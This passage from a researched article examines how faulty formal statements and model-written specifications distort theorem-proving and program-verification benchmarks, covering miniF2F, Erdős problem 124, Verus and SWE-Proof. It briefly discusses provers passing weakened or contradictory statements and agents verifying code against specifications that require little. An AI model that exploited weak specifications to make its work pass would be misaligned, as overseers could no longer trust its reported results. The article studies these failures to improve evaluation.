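$$a^2b(a-b)+b^2c(b-c)+c^2a(c-a)\ge 0$$

and to determine when equality occurs. Several versions of miniF2F keep only the inequality, so a model can earn full credit without considering equality. A version by the company Harmonic adds the missing part, that equality holds exactly when a = b = c. In a problem from 1981, contestants had to find the value f(4, 1981) of a recursively defined function, but the Lean statement asks only for a formula that links f(4, y + 1) to f(4, y).

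Contradictory hypotheses have the most drastic effect, because they make any conclusion provable. A problem in an earlier version of CombiBench concerns an infinite word in the letters a and b with minimal period N. The formal statement expressed "minimal" by requiring that no natural number smaller than N be a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and it counts as a period in Lean because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. No word therefore satisfies the hypotheses. A model proved the theorem from this contradiction, without using any of the combinatorics that the problem was meant to test. The kernel correctly accepted the proof, since it follows from the hypotheses as stated. The correct hypothesis excludes only positive periods smaller than N.

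### What the audit counted

Most of the audit's figures come from static checkers, programs that search Lean statements for risky patterns. When a checker finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove from the theorem's hypotheses that b ≤ a, and flags the subtraction if it can't. Other checkers look for a counterexample among small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10, or try to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses. If they succeed, they produce a certificate that a machine can check.

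| Benchmark | Versions | Problems, all versions | Findings | With a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

These figures are not error rates, because the audit counts forks separately and one faulty statement can appear several times. FormalMath's smaller version is a selection from the larger one, and two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements arranged differently. A single statement can also trigger several checkers, which is why ProverBench has more findings than problems.

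Many findings are only warnings. The most common, with 1,518 cases, is for division by an expression that might be zero, because Lean evaluates division by zero as 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and judged 13 to be false alarms, because the statements ruled out the problematic case in a form the checker missed.

The 398 certificates are stronger evidence, but 199 of them appear to come from axioms declared in ProverBench's files. An axiom lets a solver cite a claim without proving it, which is a serious flaw in a benchmark but doesn't show that the problem is misstated. The 55 counterexamples in the full FormalMath set are more informative. If each belongs to a different problem, about 1% of the set's 5,560 statements are provably false. The true share of faulty statements could be much higher, since static checkers have no access to the informal problem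 and can't detect translation errors such as dropping the equality case of an inequality.

### Scores that are too low or too high

To see how faults affect scores, Ammanamanchi and colleagues chose 20 problems with certified faults, corrected them by hand, and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the original statements, which were unprovable, so those scores don't measure the provers' ability. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved 3 and Kimina-Prover-8B solved 2. Twenty problems are too few to measure ability (the Wilson interval for 3 out of 20 runs from 5% to 36%), but the results show that the faults had lowered both provers' scores.

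Weakened formal statements raise provers' pass rates. ProofNet#, a human-corrected version of ProofNet, repairs many such statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that the provers they tested had lower pass rates on the repaired statements, but do not give the figures.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose a share u of a benchmark's statements is unprovable, a share w is so weak that every model proves them, and a model can prove a share p of the correctly stated problems. Its reported pass rate is then

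$$(1-u-w)\,p + w$$

With u = 10% and w = 15%, a model with p = 60% gets a reported rate of exactly 60%, even though a quarter of the statements are wrong. But a model with p = 30% gets 37.5%, and one with p = 90% gets 82.5%. The faults raise the scores of weak models and lower those of strong ones, so an accurate score for one model does not show that the benchmark is accurate for others.

Pass rates on miniF2F can be hard to compare between papers. Authors often don't say which version they used, and maintainers sometimes correct statements without recording the change, so two pass rates may refer to different theorems.

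### Erdős problem 124

In November 2025, a public dispute arose over which version of a problem a prover had solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects Paul Erdős's problems. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), Erdős sometimes stated problems ambiguously, and Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Boris Alexeev, a mathematician at Harmonic, gave problem 124 to the company's prover, Aristotle, which found a proof in Lean within hours.

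Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes Harmonic's co-founder Vlad Tenev as writing that "mathematical superintelligence is getting closer by the minute". In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, on the Lean community's chat, Nguyễn (2025) reported that Aristotle, Harmonic's AI, had proved Erdős problem 124 "all by itself". Within the hour Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, replied that someone familiar with the problem first had to confirm that the formal statement was correct.

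The problem concerns bases d₁ < d₂ < … < d_r, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(d_i − 1) add up to at least 1. The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large integer can be written as a sum of powers of the bases d_i, using each power of each base at most once. In the version that Aristotle solved, the powers include d_i⁰ = 1.

With the 1s included, the answer follows quickly from a known result, Brown's criterion. List whole numbers in increasing order, starting from 1. If no entry exceeds the sum of all earlier entries by more than 1, then every positive whole number is a sum of entries, each used at most once. Now list all the powers of all the bases together, and let x be one of them. For each base d, let dᵐ be its first power that is at least x. The powers of d below x then add up to

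$$1+d+\dots+d^{m-1}=\frac{d^m-1}{d-1}\ \ge\ \frac{x-1}{d-1}$$

The sum over the bases is at least x − 1 because the fractions 1/(d_i − 1) add up to at least 1. Brown's criterion therefore applies, and the proof covers every positive integer, not just the large ones.

Bloom joined the thread about three hours after it began and explained that Erdős had posed two versions. The easier one appeared in two obscure problem collections in 1997. The harder one, from a 1996 paper by Erdős, Burr, Graham and Li, allows only d_iᵏ and higher powers, for any fixed k of at least 1. It also requires that the bases have no common factor, since otherwise all the sums would share it. The short argument fails without the 1s because the earlier entries can add up to too little. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page in its collection of formal conjectures, includes both versions. It credits Alexeev and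 Aristotle with solving the 1997 version, and in May 2026 it still listed the 1996 version as a conjecture.

Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe the episode as a misformalization, an error in translating the problem into Lean. Bloom's account suggests that the discrepancy arose before the translation. He judged the Lean proof and statement correct for a problem that Erdős did ask in at least one source. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version in 1997 and miswritten it. Finding the difference took someone who knew the 1996 paper. Comparing the Lean code with the website's text would not have exposed it, because Alexeev's statement was a stronger version of that text.

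The same difficulty affects later counts of solved problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) describes an agent that attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, resolved nine, and found several misformalizations. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, found that those nine statements belong to seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously resolved four. Problem 741, for example, depends on what "density" means. The agent disproved the statement under one reading and proved it under another, while a third remained open.

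### Testing the remedies

Static checkers take little compute, and anyone can verify their certificates. They also catch mistakes that careful people miss. ProofNet#, the human-corrected version of ProofNet, still contained a statement for which a machine found a counterexample. A detailed human audit of miniF2F had produced a repaired release in two versions, and the checkers found eight certified faults in each. They found none in Harmonic's version of miniF2F, though it could still contain errors of meaning.

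Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed language models the informal problem and the Lean statement together and asked them to look for errors of meaning. They used 92 problems with known labels and asked about six kinds of error in each, for a total of 552 judgments. GPT-5.2 flagged 91% of the real errors (recall), but only 24% of its flags were right (precision). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a recall of 87% and a precision of 30%. Both models did best on wrong definitions and incomplete specifications, and did poorly on translations that include everything but express it wrongly, such as one with contradictory premises. GPT-5.2 did even worse at spotting errors in the informal problem itself.

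GPT-5.2's overall accuracy was 54.6%. Combined with its recall and precision, this implies that about 15% of the 552 judgments involved a real error and that the model also flagged about half of the others. A flag from GPT-5.2 is therefore weak evidence, since it less than doubles the odds of an error. The absence of a flag is more useful, because only about 3% of unflagged cases contained the error in question. At the same rates, screening FormalMath's 5,560 problems would cost about $400 in model use and produce about 19,000 flags for people to check. Both models are about a year old, and current ones may do better.

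Human review is easier for a small benchmark. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark has 68 conjectures from the Erdős collection, all open in August 2026. Fifty of the Lean statements came from Google DeepMind's collection, and when that collection had several versions of a problem, Bloom chose the most representative one. A model-based pipeline translated the other 18, and Bloom checked each translation. When a problem was ambiguous, he chose the question that best captured its spirit, usually the hardest. In the main evaluation, GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five.

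In this benchmark a model may prove either the conjecture or its negation, so a false conjecture is no longer impossible to solve. That removes one cause of scores that are too low, but it makes faithful statements more important. If the olympiad problem about red points had been posed this way without requiring distinct points, a model could have earned credit for disproving it by putting all 997 in the same place. An unexpectedly easy proof or disproof is a reason to reread the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues note that Aristotle's work on the Erdős collection exposed other errors in this way, including a formal version of problem 480 that required m ≠ 0 instead of n ≠ 0.

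A pass rate can also account for faithfulness. In *TheoremForge*, Yicheng Tao and Xu (2026) built a system that translates informal problems into Lean and then tries to prove them. They report a proof rate, the share of problems for which Lean accepts a proof, and a verified rate, which also requires a majority of six other models to judge the formal statement faithful. On 2,000 problems, the system's verified rate was 12.6%, compared with 8.6% when the specialist translation and proving models worked without it.

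The share of problems with an accepted proof can be noticeably higher than the share with an accepted proof of a faithful statement. In a trial on 100 problems, the system with Gemini 3 Flash produced 29 accepted proofs, and the judges considered the statement faithful in 23 of them. Across the trial's seven models and the baseline, the judges rejected 20 of 181 accepted proofs.

Such a check matters most after the proving stage, because weak statements are easier to prove. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful and so weak that the prover always succeeds on them, and it proves 12% of the rest. Lean then accepts 164 proofs, and 30% of them are of the wrong theorem, although only 5% of the translations were unfaithful. If the judges uphold 90% of the faithful statements and half of the unfaithful ones, the verified rate is 12.8%, while the true share of problems with a faithful statement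 and an accepted proof is 11.4%. A verified rate is an estimate that depends on the judges' error rates, and it has no soundness bound. Tao and Xu's system also uses a model judge to filter translations before the proving stage, so a model has already missed the errors that reach the final vote.

Checking a proof that a person has written requires a faithful translation of both the statement and each step. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) studied *LeanSide*, a system for undergraduates, with 23 participants alongside its use in a course. A student types a proof in ordinary language or uploads a photo of a handwritten one. Language models translate it into Lean and try to supply the formal details, Lean checks the result, and the student gets feedback in ordinary language. The translation must not repair the student's mistakes, or a flawed proof would pass.

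A student can get a warning about a correct step, because Lean may reject the step if a model mistranslated it or failed to fill in a detail that the student reasonably left out. Guo and colleagues therefore made the system display its interpretation of each step beside the student's words. A student who gets a warning can compare the two and see whether the error is in the proof or in the translation.

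## Verified programs whose specifications a model wrote

As with a mistranslated theorem, the proof of a verified program can be valid even though the specification does not match what the user wanted. The risk is greater when one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, because a program is easier to verify against a specification that requires little.

Until recently, proofs were harder for models to write than specifications. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi et al., 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems. From a problem's description, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code 97.5% of the time and a correct specification 57.2% of the time. Given both, it found a proof on the first attempt for only 13.8% of the problems. By October 2026, such proofs had become cheap. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) translated the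 benchmark's code and specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems at an average cost of $1.35. Opus could test and revise its proofs, so the two results are not directly comparable. In both proof tests, experts had already checked the specifications.

In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examine the quality of model-written specifications in files that the verifier has accepted.

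### What acceptance certifies

Their verifier, Verus, checks programs in Rust, a widely used programming language. A function's specification has two parts. The precondition P describes the inputs that the function has to handle, and the postcondition Q describes what must be true of the output. The file also contains proof steps, such as facts that stay true on every pass through a loop, and an automatic solver uses them to check the code. Acceptance establishes

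$$\{P\}\;C\;\{Q\}$$

This is Tony Hoare's 1969 notation for the claim that whenever an input satisfies P and the code C finishes, the output satisfies Q. P, C and Q all come from the same file, and the check does not use the user's request.

Two kinds of specification make the claim empty. If the precondition P is impossible, such as "n > 5 and n < 3", no input satisfies it, so the claim holds for any code. If the postcondition Q is always true, such as "the result equals itself", or is missing, any output satisfies the claim.

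Empty specifications can arise without an attempt to cheat. Houdini, an older tool that uses no language model, generates candidate conditions from templates and deletes those that a verifier refutes. A verifier never refutes a precondition, because the code may assume it, so contradictory preconditions accumulate. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared Houdini with another older tool and with prompted language models on Java programs. Houdini had the highest verification rate, 94.2% on one of the two benchmarks. But in 90.7% of its verified specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition rejected every valid input in the tests. Across all the tools and models, 22.7% of the 14,936 verified specifications had no postcondition.

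*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced a published method in which a model writes programs in Dafny. With Claude Opus 4.7, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. The example in the prompt put the expected outputs in statements that Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. Most of the programs were right, since 92.6% of all attempts passed HumanEval's tests, but Dafny's acceptance did not establish this.

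### Too weak, too strong, or both

Other specifications impose requirements, but not the right ones. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a function has to return a shortest list from a non-empty collection S. The generated specification requires the returned list to have the minimum length, but not to belong to S. For S = {[1,2],[3]}, the only right answer is [3], but the specification also permits [9]. A function that found the length of the shortest list and returned a list of that many nines would pass verification. The actual code may be correct, but passing verification doesn't establish that.

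A specification can also be too strong, or too strong in one part and too weak in another. Misu and colleagues give an example for a Java function that swaps the case of a letter and leaves other characters unchanged. For a lowercase letter, the model's postcondition requires only that the result be some capital letter, so "a" could become "Q". For any other character, it requires nothing. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the function handles correctly. The verifier accepts the specification, and its verdict doesn't show that the postcondition should be stronger and the precondition weaker.

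Wang and colleagues look for such faults by checking four implications between the model's specification (P, Q) and a reference specification (P₀, Q₀) for the same task. The examples in the table come from *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026). In these examples, the task is to find the first position of a number k in a sorted list, or return −1 if k is missing.

| Implication | What is wrong if it is false | Example |
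|---|---|---|
| P₀ ⇒ P | The precondition excludes inputs that it should admit | It requires each entry to be larger than the last, which excludes 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
| Q ⇒ Q₀ | The postcondition permits wrong outputs | It accepts any position of k, even if it is not the first |
| P ⇒ P₀ | The precondition admits inputs that the reference excludes | It does not require the list to be sorted |
| Q₀ ⇒ Q | The postcondition rules out right outputs | It does not allow −1 |

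The first two implications matter most to someone who wants to use an accepted program. By the first, any input that satisfies the reference precondition P₀ also satisfies P. Verus has proved that the output then satisfies Q, so by the second implication the output also satisfies Q₀. The program therefore meets the reference specification, even if the model's specification differs from it.

Wang and colleagues call a specification sound (strong enough) if the first two implications hold, complete (not too strong) if the last two hold, and equivalent to the reference if all four do. These terms describe the specification, not the verifier, and Xie and colleagues use "sound" and "complete" the other way round.

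### Checking a specification step by step

After Verus accepts a file, Wang and colleagues apply three checks:

1. **Emptiness.** Verus tries to prove that P is always false, and separately that Q is always true. Either proof shows that the specification is empty.
2. **Comparison with the reference.** Verus tries to prove each of the four implications.
3. **Input–output cases.** Verus tests the specification on concrete values. It must accept right outputs, reject wrong outputs, and exclude invalid inputs.

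For the shortest-list function, both emptiness proofs fail, as they should. The two preconditions are the same, so each implies the other. The reference postcondition implies the generated one, which only omits a requirement, but the generated one does not imply the reference, as the counterexample [9] shows. The specification is therefore complete but not sound. An input–output case that pairs {[1,2],[3]} with the wrong output [9] would expose the same fault.

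In a wrong-output case, the specification must admit the input and then reject the output. Otherwise, a specification whose precondition no input could meet would pass every such case. An invalid input counts as rejected if either the specification rejects it or the program crashes on it, so a crash can hide a missing precondition.

A proof attempt can succeed, fail or run out of time, but only success shows whether the implication holds. A true implication may go unproved because the solver needed a hint. The test can also be too strict, because it compares the postconditions on all inputs, including those that both preconditions exclude. Suppose both preconditions require n ≥ 0, the reference postcondition requires the result to be n, and the model's requires it to be |n|. The two specifications agree on every permitted input, but the comparison fails at n = −1.

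Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, ran into the first of these problems. They had 29 pairs of specifications that had passed all their tests, each pair with one written by a person and one by a model for the same task. Their automated prover showed that the specifications were equivalent in 9 pairs and that one implied the other in 3 more. The researchers inspected those 3 pairs by hand and found that all were equivalent.

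### How much acceptance says about quality

Wang and colleagues tested five models on 762 tasks: GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and two DeepSeek models, all well behind current ones. They used four workflows, which are systems that prompt a model, run the verifier and let the model repair its errors. Nine of the 20 possible pairs of model and workflow were tested, and each pair attempted every task twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. This produced 13,716 files, which the paper calls artifacts. Verus accepted 7,134 of them, including 53 that contained no executable version of the required function. The quality results cover the other 7,081 accepted files.

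For comparison, Wang and colleagues scored 1,774 files that were well formed but whose proofs had failed.

| Measure | Accepted files | Files whose proof failed |
|---|---|---|
| Proved strong enough (sound) | 69.4% | 37.9% |
| Proved not too strong (complete) | 55.2% | 22.0% |
| Proved equivalent to the reference | 46.8% | 14.5% |
| Right outputs accepted, on average | 90.7% | 77.7% |
| Wrong outputs rejected, on average | 95.8% | 81.0% |

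An accepted file is about three times as likely as a failed one to have a specification that Verus can prove equivalent to the reference. Task difficulty may explain part of the difference, since an easy task makes both a good specification and a successful proof more likely.

Only 42.3% of the accepted files passed all three checks, while 53.5% were flagged by at least one and 4.2% had an incomplete check. Over half of the flagged files failed only the comparison with the reference, where a failed proof may be a false alarm. The evidence was firmer for 44.7% of the flagged files, which had either a counterexample or a proof that the specification was empty. So about 24% of all accepted files had a demonstrated fault, assuming the references are right, and another 29% had a suspected one.

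Many of the 3,765 files that the comparison flagged may be usable. In 1,599 of them, the specification was provably strong enough and failed only because Verus could not prove that it was not too strong. By the argument above, those programs meet the reference specification. The 69.4% in the table is a better guide than the 42.3% for someone who only needs the program to do what the reference requires.

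Empty specifications were rare here, at about 1.5% of accepted files, but their frequency depended on the workflow. With GPT-4o and worked examples, AutoVerus did better than StarVerus on acceptance alone, with 77.0% of its files accepted compared with 73.4%. But Verus proved the postcondition always true, and the specification therefore empty, in about 13% of AutoVerus's scored files, accepted or not, compared with 0.4% of StarVerus's.

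The acceptance rate also can't be used to rank the better models. The table shows results for StarVerus with worked examples on the 762 tasks. The last column is the product of the three before it.

| Model | Accepted | Passed all available cases | Of those, proved equivalent | Files that did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 672 | 67.4% | 60.9% | 276 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 610 | 70.0% | 64.9% | 277 |
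| Qwen3-Coder | 590 | 71.7% | 64.1% | 271 |
| GPT-4o | 558 | 69.0% | 62.9% | 242 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 487 | 70.4% | 67.3% | 231 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner had 82 more accepted files than Qwen3-Coder but only about five more that passed the cases and matched the reference. Each model made one attempt per task in each setting, so that difference of about five could easily be due to chance. The two models with the fewest accepted files also come last in the final column, so a large difference in acceptance is still informative.

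### What input–output cases miss

The input–output cases rejected 23.6% of the accepted files. A failed case usually supplies a counterexample that a person or model can act on. Passing every case is much weaker evidence than failing one. Of the 4,749 files that passed every available case, Verus could prove that 78.7% were strong enough and that 63.2% were equivalent to the reference.

To find out which faults the cases miss, Wang and colleagues made 943 small changes, each in a known direction, to files whose specifications were equivalent to their references. These were changes such as deleting a clause or replacing n ≥ 0 with n > 0. They kept only changes after which Verus still accepted the file.

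| Change to the specification | Variants | Caught by the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition admits fewer inputs | 394 | 391 |
| Precondition admits more inputs | 62 | 46 |
| Postcondition permits more outputs | 415 | 334 |
| Postcondition permits fewer outputs | 72 | 0 |

Some changes went undetected because the suite lacked inputs that would expose them. In one task, the precondition required N > 0 and an array of length N. Deleting "N > 0" should have made the precondition accept some invalid inputs, but every invalid input in the suite also had an array of the wrong length, so the remaining condition still rejected it. To catch such changes, a suite needs invalid inputs that each break only one rule.

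The zero in the last row has a different cause. Verus had proved that the program meets the stricter postcondition, and the right outputs in the suite came from a reference program that presumably behaves the same way, so they meet it too. The strictness does no harm to someone who uses that program, but it matters if someone reuses the specification for another one. If two lists tie for shortest, a specification that demands the earlier one would reject a correct program that returns the later one.

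### When the reference is wrong

All these results depend on the reference programs and specifications, some of which are wrong. The input–output cases are not an independent check, because Wang and colleagues used those same references to label them.

Wang and colleagues searched for suspicious references, partly by looking for ones that differed in the same way from several models' files. One rule selected a reference if it had been compared with at least six accepted files and at least 80% of those files, from three or more models, appeared to guarantee more than the reference did. The search selected 61 of the 762 references. Two reviewers and an expert examined these, and 36 counted as candidate defects. Of the 36, twenty omitted a guarantee, seven stated a condition incorrectly, six were empty, and three involved a property that Verus specifications cannot express.

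The search deliberately picked references that were likely to be faulty, so 36 out of 61 is not an error rate for the benchmark. The 36 are 4.7% of all the references, and nobody reviewed the 701 that the search did not pick. The reviewers compared each reference with the program it described, not with the original task.

One defect resembles the shortest-list example, but the error was in the reference. A function called min_array should return the smallest element of an array, but the reference did not require the result to be an element of the array. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from a translation from Dafny. Eleven accepted files, from five models, included the missing requirement, and the comparison had flagged them all as too strong. When Wang and colleagues added the requirement to the reference, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to it. The last one failed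 because the comparison of postconditions does not assume that the array is non-empty.

Because models can make the same mistake, Wang and colleagues recommend changing a reference only if the task requires the extra guarantee and the original program still passes verification.

References that are too weak make good specifications look too strong, so the 46.8% equivalence rate may be too low. They also make it easier for a poor specification to count as strong enough, so the 69.4% may be too high.

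Expert reviewers can miss postconditions that permit wrong outputs. At least two experts reviewed each problem in *VeriContest*, but Xie and colleagues still found 60 such postconditions by testing them on deliberately incorrect answers. One task asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted array, or −1 for both if the number is absent. Its postcondition accepted [−9, −8] because it did not require each position to be either −1 or non-negative.

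### Testing specifications without a reference

Yang and colleagues test each specification on concrete inputs and outputs instead of comparing it with a reference. They asked six models to write specifications in Rocq for the 164 HumanEval tasks. Each specification had to compile, and then a prover, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, had to prove that the specification accepts every correct output in the test suite, an average of 756 per task. The prover then looked for wrong outputs that the specification accepts. Ten wrong outputs per task came from versions of the correct program with deliberate bugs.

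This method can expose a specification that no correct program could meet. For a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list, Claude 4.5 Opus wrote a specification that compiles but fails when the longest string occurs twice. It requires every copy of the answer to appear no later than any of the longest strings. In the list ["a", "a"], the copies are at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0.

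Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, with 28.0% of its specifications passing every stage, and DeepSeek-V3.1 scored lowest, with 1.2%. But the same prover proved all the right outputs for only 30.5% of the specifications that people had written and reviewed. Gemini's specifications thus did almost as well as the human ones, and most of the gap to 100% may reflect the prover's limits, since each task has 756 cases and even a low failure rate per case can keep a specification from passing.

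Failed proofs also count differently at different stages. A specification fails the test if the prover can't prove that it accepts a right output, but passes if the prover can't prove that it accepts a wrong one. In the experiment, every specification that accepted all the right outputs also passed the test on wrong outputs. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the specifications were precise, but it could also mean that the prover missed some faults. Wang and colleagues use the stricter rule that Verus must prove that the specification rejects a wrong output.

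Misu and colleagues remove this ambiguity by trying to prove that a specification accepts a case and, separately, that it rejects the case. If neither proof succeeds, the case does not count. Agarwal and colleagues avoid proofs by turning Verus specifications into programs they can run. Their 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, and the tests include inputs that contestants designed to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, and the other leading models did so on 51.1% to 57.8%. A language model that judged the same specifications by reading them missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

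Models can also use such tests while they write specifications. Misu and colleagues call a postcondition adequate if it accepts at least three quarters of the right outputs and rejects at least three quarters of the wrong ones, though this label matched human judgments of overall adequacy on only 67 of 100 specifications. On 120 Java methods, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex produced specifications that passed verification for 88% of the methods and were also adequate for 60% of the methods. When the model could see test scores for its drafts, the adequate share rose to 75% and the verification rate did not change. The final scores used tests it had not seen. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, the feedback would have seemed harmful if judged only by the verification rate, which fell from 86% to 74%, but the adequate share rose from 52% to 62%. The verification rate fell because stronger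 postconditions are harder to prove.

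## Proofs compared with tests in real software

Competitive-programming tasks involve single functions with written requirements. A bug report from a large project may describe only a symptom, and the fix must work with thousands of lines of existing code. Programmers usually judge such fixes by running tests. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) measured what machine-checked proofs add to testing.

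They started from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Nearly half come from Django, a framework for building websites. Each issue comes with the repository as it was before the repair, the maintainers' patch and a set of hidden tests. The median patch adds four lines and removes two. The median issue has one hidden test that fails before the repair and must pass after it, and 50 that must keep passing.

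For every issue, Ma and colleagues used agents to write a formal specification, an implementation that verifies against it, and a version with the original bug, which has to fail verification. They did this separately for three verifiers:

- **Nagini** checks Python functions annotated with preconditions and postconditions, using an automatic solver.
- **Velvet** checks programs in a small language embedded in Lean, also with a solver.
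- **Lean** checks a proof that an agent has written.

These verifiers all check a small model of the functions that the repair changes, not the repository's own code. If those functions call others that stay the same, the model may rely on axioms, meaning unproved assumptions about what the unchanged functions do. The 500 specifications use 264 axioms in Nagini, 80 in Velvet and 3 in Lean. Ma and colleagues tested the axioms by running the real functions, and none failed in the final benchmark.

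They also tried to get wrong implementations past the specifications. In one Django issue, an object in memory should lose its identifier when Django deletes its database record, but a shortcut for simple deletions skipped this step. An early Nagini specification for this issue accepted two wrong implementations, so the agents rewrote it. A language-model auditor then submitted 20 implementations designed to get past the new version. Nagini accepted only one, which was a correct alternative that passed the hidden tests.

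### Scoring by tests, proof and audit

The agent in the experiment was Claude Opus 4.8, which had up to 250 steps to read the repository, edit it and run commands. It could run the existing tests but not the hidden ones. Under the joint score, an attempt passes only if it meets three conditions:

1. The patch passes the hidden tests.
2. The agent's formal implementation verifies against the specification.
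3. At least two of three auditors agree that the verified implementation corresponds to the patch.

The third condition is needed because the tests check one piece of code and the verifier checks another. On the deletion issue, Opus added one line to Django that clears the object's identifier, then wrote a short Nagini model of such an object and proved that its identifier is empty after a deletion. Without the third condition, an agent could prove something about a trivial model and submit an unrelated patch that happened to pass the tests.

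Language models still judge whether the model and the patch correspond, and they can accept wrong answers. These auditors see only attempts that have met the other two conditions, so their decisions can lower the number of passes but not raise it. Across all the runs, they confirmed 99.5% of the 4,987 attempts that reached them. Ma and colleagues did not measure how many mismatches the auditors missed.

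The settings differ in what the agent receives and in what counts as a pass. For comparison, Ma and colleagues also wrote each specification in structured English, with sentences such as "when a user deletes a record, the system shall clear its identifier". No verifier can check these English specifications, so an auditor looks for behaviour of the patch that violates the formal specification of the same issue. The table gives the percentage of the 500 issues passed. Settings with neither a verifier nor a specification have the same figure in every column.

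| What the agent receives or must do | What counts as a pass | Nagini | Velvet | Lean | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | Tests | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| No help | Tests and search for violations | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Writes its own specification | Tests | 85.6 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 84.2 |
| Writes its own specification | Joint score (English: tests and search) | 84.0 | 85.4 | 84.6 | 57.2 |
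| Is told where to edit | Tests | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| Is told where to edit, writes its own specification | Joint score (English: tests and search) | 92.0 | 91.8 | 89.6 | 64.6 |
| Receives a correct specification | Tests | 96.2 | 94.0 | 95.2 | 97.8 |
| Receives a correct specification | Joint score (English: tests and search) | 95.0 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 80.0 |

### What the hidden tests missed

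Without help, Opus wrote patches that passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 issues. For each of these patches, the auditor then tried to write another test that Opus's patch failed and the maintainers' patch passed. It succeeded for 134 of the 425 patches (31.5%), leaving 291. Ma and colleagues describe this as 26.8% of the accepted patches, but 26.8 is the drop in percentage points across all 500 issues.

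The appendix contradicts itself about this measurement. One passage says the audit of the unaided patches had not been done, but a table lists a complete run. The English setting gives some independent support, since the same kind of search overturned 32% of the accepted patches there.

A patch that differs from the maintainers' is not always wrong. In an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user complained that a probability threshold could exceed 1 and suggested capping it. The maintainers set it to infinity instead, and the hidden tests require infinity, so a programmer who followed the user's suggestion would fail them. Ma and colleagues discard a violation if it concerns something the task does not require, but when an issue is loosely worded, deciding what the task requires is also a matter of judgement.

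The search overturned a far larger share of the accepted patches on the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. On 242 of its issues, the pass rate fell from 61.2% to 17.4%, so the search overturned about 72% of the patches that had passed the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues attribute this to hidden tests that exercise less of the changed behaviour. Vague issue descriptions may also contribute, because the repairs are about ten times as long as those in SWE-bench Verified but the descriptions are hardly longer.

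### Whether a specification has to be formal

When Opus received a correct formal specification, the joint score averaged only 0.9 percentage points below the test score. With an English specification, the search for violations lowered the pass rate by 17.8 points. Ma and colleagues conclude that only formal specifications close the gap that the tests leave.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two groups of patches faced different checks. A patch from a formal setting had to correspond to a verified implementation, but nobody searched it for violations as they did with patches from the English settings. When the agent wrote its own specifications, the difference does not show that English is worse at describing behaviour, according to the appendix. The formal check is also easier to pass in that case, because the agent proves its code against its own specification.

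A proof against a correct specification still covers every input that the specification admits, whereas a search that finds no violation may have missed one. Formality is therefore valuable for checking the patch, but it doesn't seem to have helped the agent write it, since the highest test score in the table, 97.8%, came from the English specifications.

### Writing a specification and receiving one

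Opus gained nothing from writing its own specification and verifying an implementation against it. Its test scores ranged from 83.8% to 85.6%, compared with 85.0% without help. In four repeated runs with Nagini, it scored an average of a quarter of a point lower than the unaided agent, a difference well within chance. It also read about 438,000 tokens per attempt, compared with 200,000 without help.

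A correct specification raised the test score to between 94.0% and 96.2%. Part of this gain came from learning where to edit, because the specification names the functions that the repair changes. An agent told only the location scored 88.2% in the main results, which leaves an average of 6.9 points for the rest of the specification. However, four location-only runs in the appendix averaged 92.3%, which leaves about 4 points. On the 71 issues whose repair touches several files, location alone accounts for the whole gain.

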